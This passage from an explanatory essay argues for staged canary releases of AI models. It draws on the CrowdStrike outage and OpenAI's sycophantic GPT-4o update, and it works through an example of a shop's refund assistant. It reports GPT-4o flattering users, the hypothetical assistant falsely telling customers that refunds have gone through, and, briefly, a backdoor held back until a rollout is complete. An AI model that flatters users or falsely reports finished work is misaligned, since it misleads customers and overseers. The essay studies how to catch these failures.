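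CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the patterns could refer to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When a pattern required the 21st, the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. The tests had not revealed this because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read one. A separate validation tool passed the July file because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

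CrowdStrike had already released four sets of these patterns that spring without trouble. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the company's reasons for trusting the July update. But the earlier patterns had wildcards in the 21st place too, so they provided no evidence about what would happen without one there, just as rerunning a harmless prompt a thousand times provides no evidence about how a model will respond to a harmful one.

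The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to pattern files, which went straight to everyone. A canary release to a few dozen machines would probably have revealed the fault, because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification.

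CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, it reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again. It has since corrected the mismatch, stopped the program from reading past its data, and added tests that use a specific value in every field. It now releases pattern files in stages too, pausing after each one to collect data, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

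A new line in the system prompt needs a canary release, just as a new model does, because it reaches every conversation at once. The shop could easily make the same distinction here, testing and releasing a new model carefully but treating the new line as mere configuration.

### A live trial with the wrong measure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The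 company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

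The trial used real users and the live service, so it avoided most of the errors of a sandbox. But it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. People often enjoy being agreed with, so sycophancy can improve all of these measures, and a larger trial would have made the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update had also added thumbs ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

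The shop could be misled in the same way. A customer who reads that a refund has gone through will probably rate the chat highly, and will complain only a week later, when the money hasn't arrived. If the shop judges its canary by ratings at the end of each chat, a version that makes more false claims could score higher. Error reports won't reveal the false claims either, because the server delivers those messages without an error. The team has to check the refund records, as in the sandbox tests.

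OpenAI has promised to block a release over behavior problems even when live trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. That seems right for sycophancy, but people's impressions can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe a trial of a new default view in Word for Android phones. Most of the volunteers who commented said they really liked it because it made documents easier to edit. In the usage data, people who edited or created documents, about 30% of the total, used Word more. The rest only read documents and used it less, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

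### Staged releases of AI models in 2026

OpenAI released its two most recent major models in different ways. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the model would arrive in phases. Only selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers could use it at first, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached paying ChatGPT users, Codex and the API on the same day, November 17. A launch like this can still follow smaller trials, because use by a company's own staff can serve as a first stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's internal deployment separately.

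Releasing a powerful model to selected customers first gives the developer more control over who can misuse it. But this is less useful for predicting how the model will behave after full release, because a security company's requests, for example, are unlike those of someone who wants a refund. Releasing it first to a random 5% of all users would give a better forecast but less control.

Anthropic has promised to release risky changes to Claude Code gradually, although testing on its canary group didn't reveal the server bugs of August 2025. A company that keeps monitoring records can also search them later for a kind of failure it wasn't tracking at the time, as Anthropic did after its models' cybersecurity incidents.

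### Is it acceptable to find faults this way?

The main objection to gradual release is that it finds faults by letting them harm customers, usually without the customers' consent. Releasing to everyone at once would harm more people, but most of the extra harm would come between the team recognizing a problem and fixing it. If the team needs to see ten false refunds before it recognizes the problem, ten customers will get one whether the new version has 5% of the traffic or all of it.

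Suppose the new assistant makes a false refund claim in 1% of conversations, and the shop notices after ten cases and takes another two days to respond. After a full release, the first ten cases appear within three hours and about 164 more follow before the shop responds, for a total of about 174. With a 5% canary, the first ten cases take about two and a half days to appear and about eight more follow, for a total of about 18. This is a good argument for the canary when the shop can correct the mistake with an apology and a payment.

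The case for gradual release is much weaker for rare and severe harm. If the assistant leaks a customer's bank details once in a million conversations, a week-long canary has about a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem, while the chance of at least one leak over the following year is 95%. Even if a leak does occur during the canary, a rollback can't undo it. Google's guide states in a footnote that its method for calculating a canary's risk covers availability but not incidents such as data leaks.

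Delayed harm causes a similar problem. A week is too short to reveal a fault that develops over three months of accumulated notes, and someone who has planted a backdoor can wait to use it until the rollout is complete. The shop could run the canary for longer, but each extra month delays any improvements in the new version, including fixes for failures customers already have with the old one.
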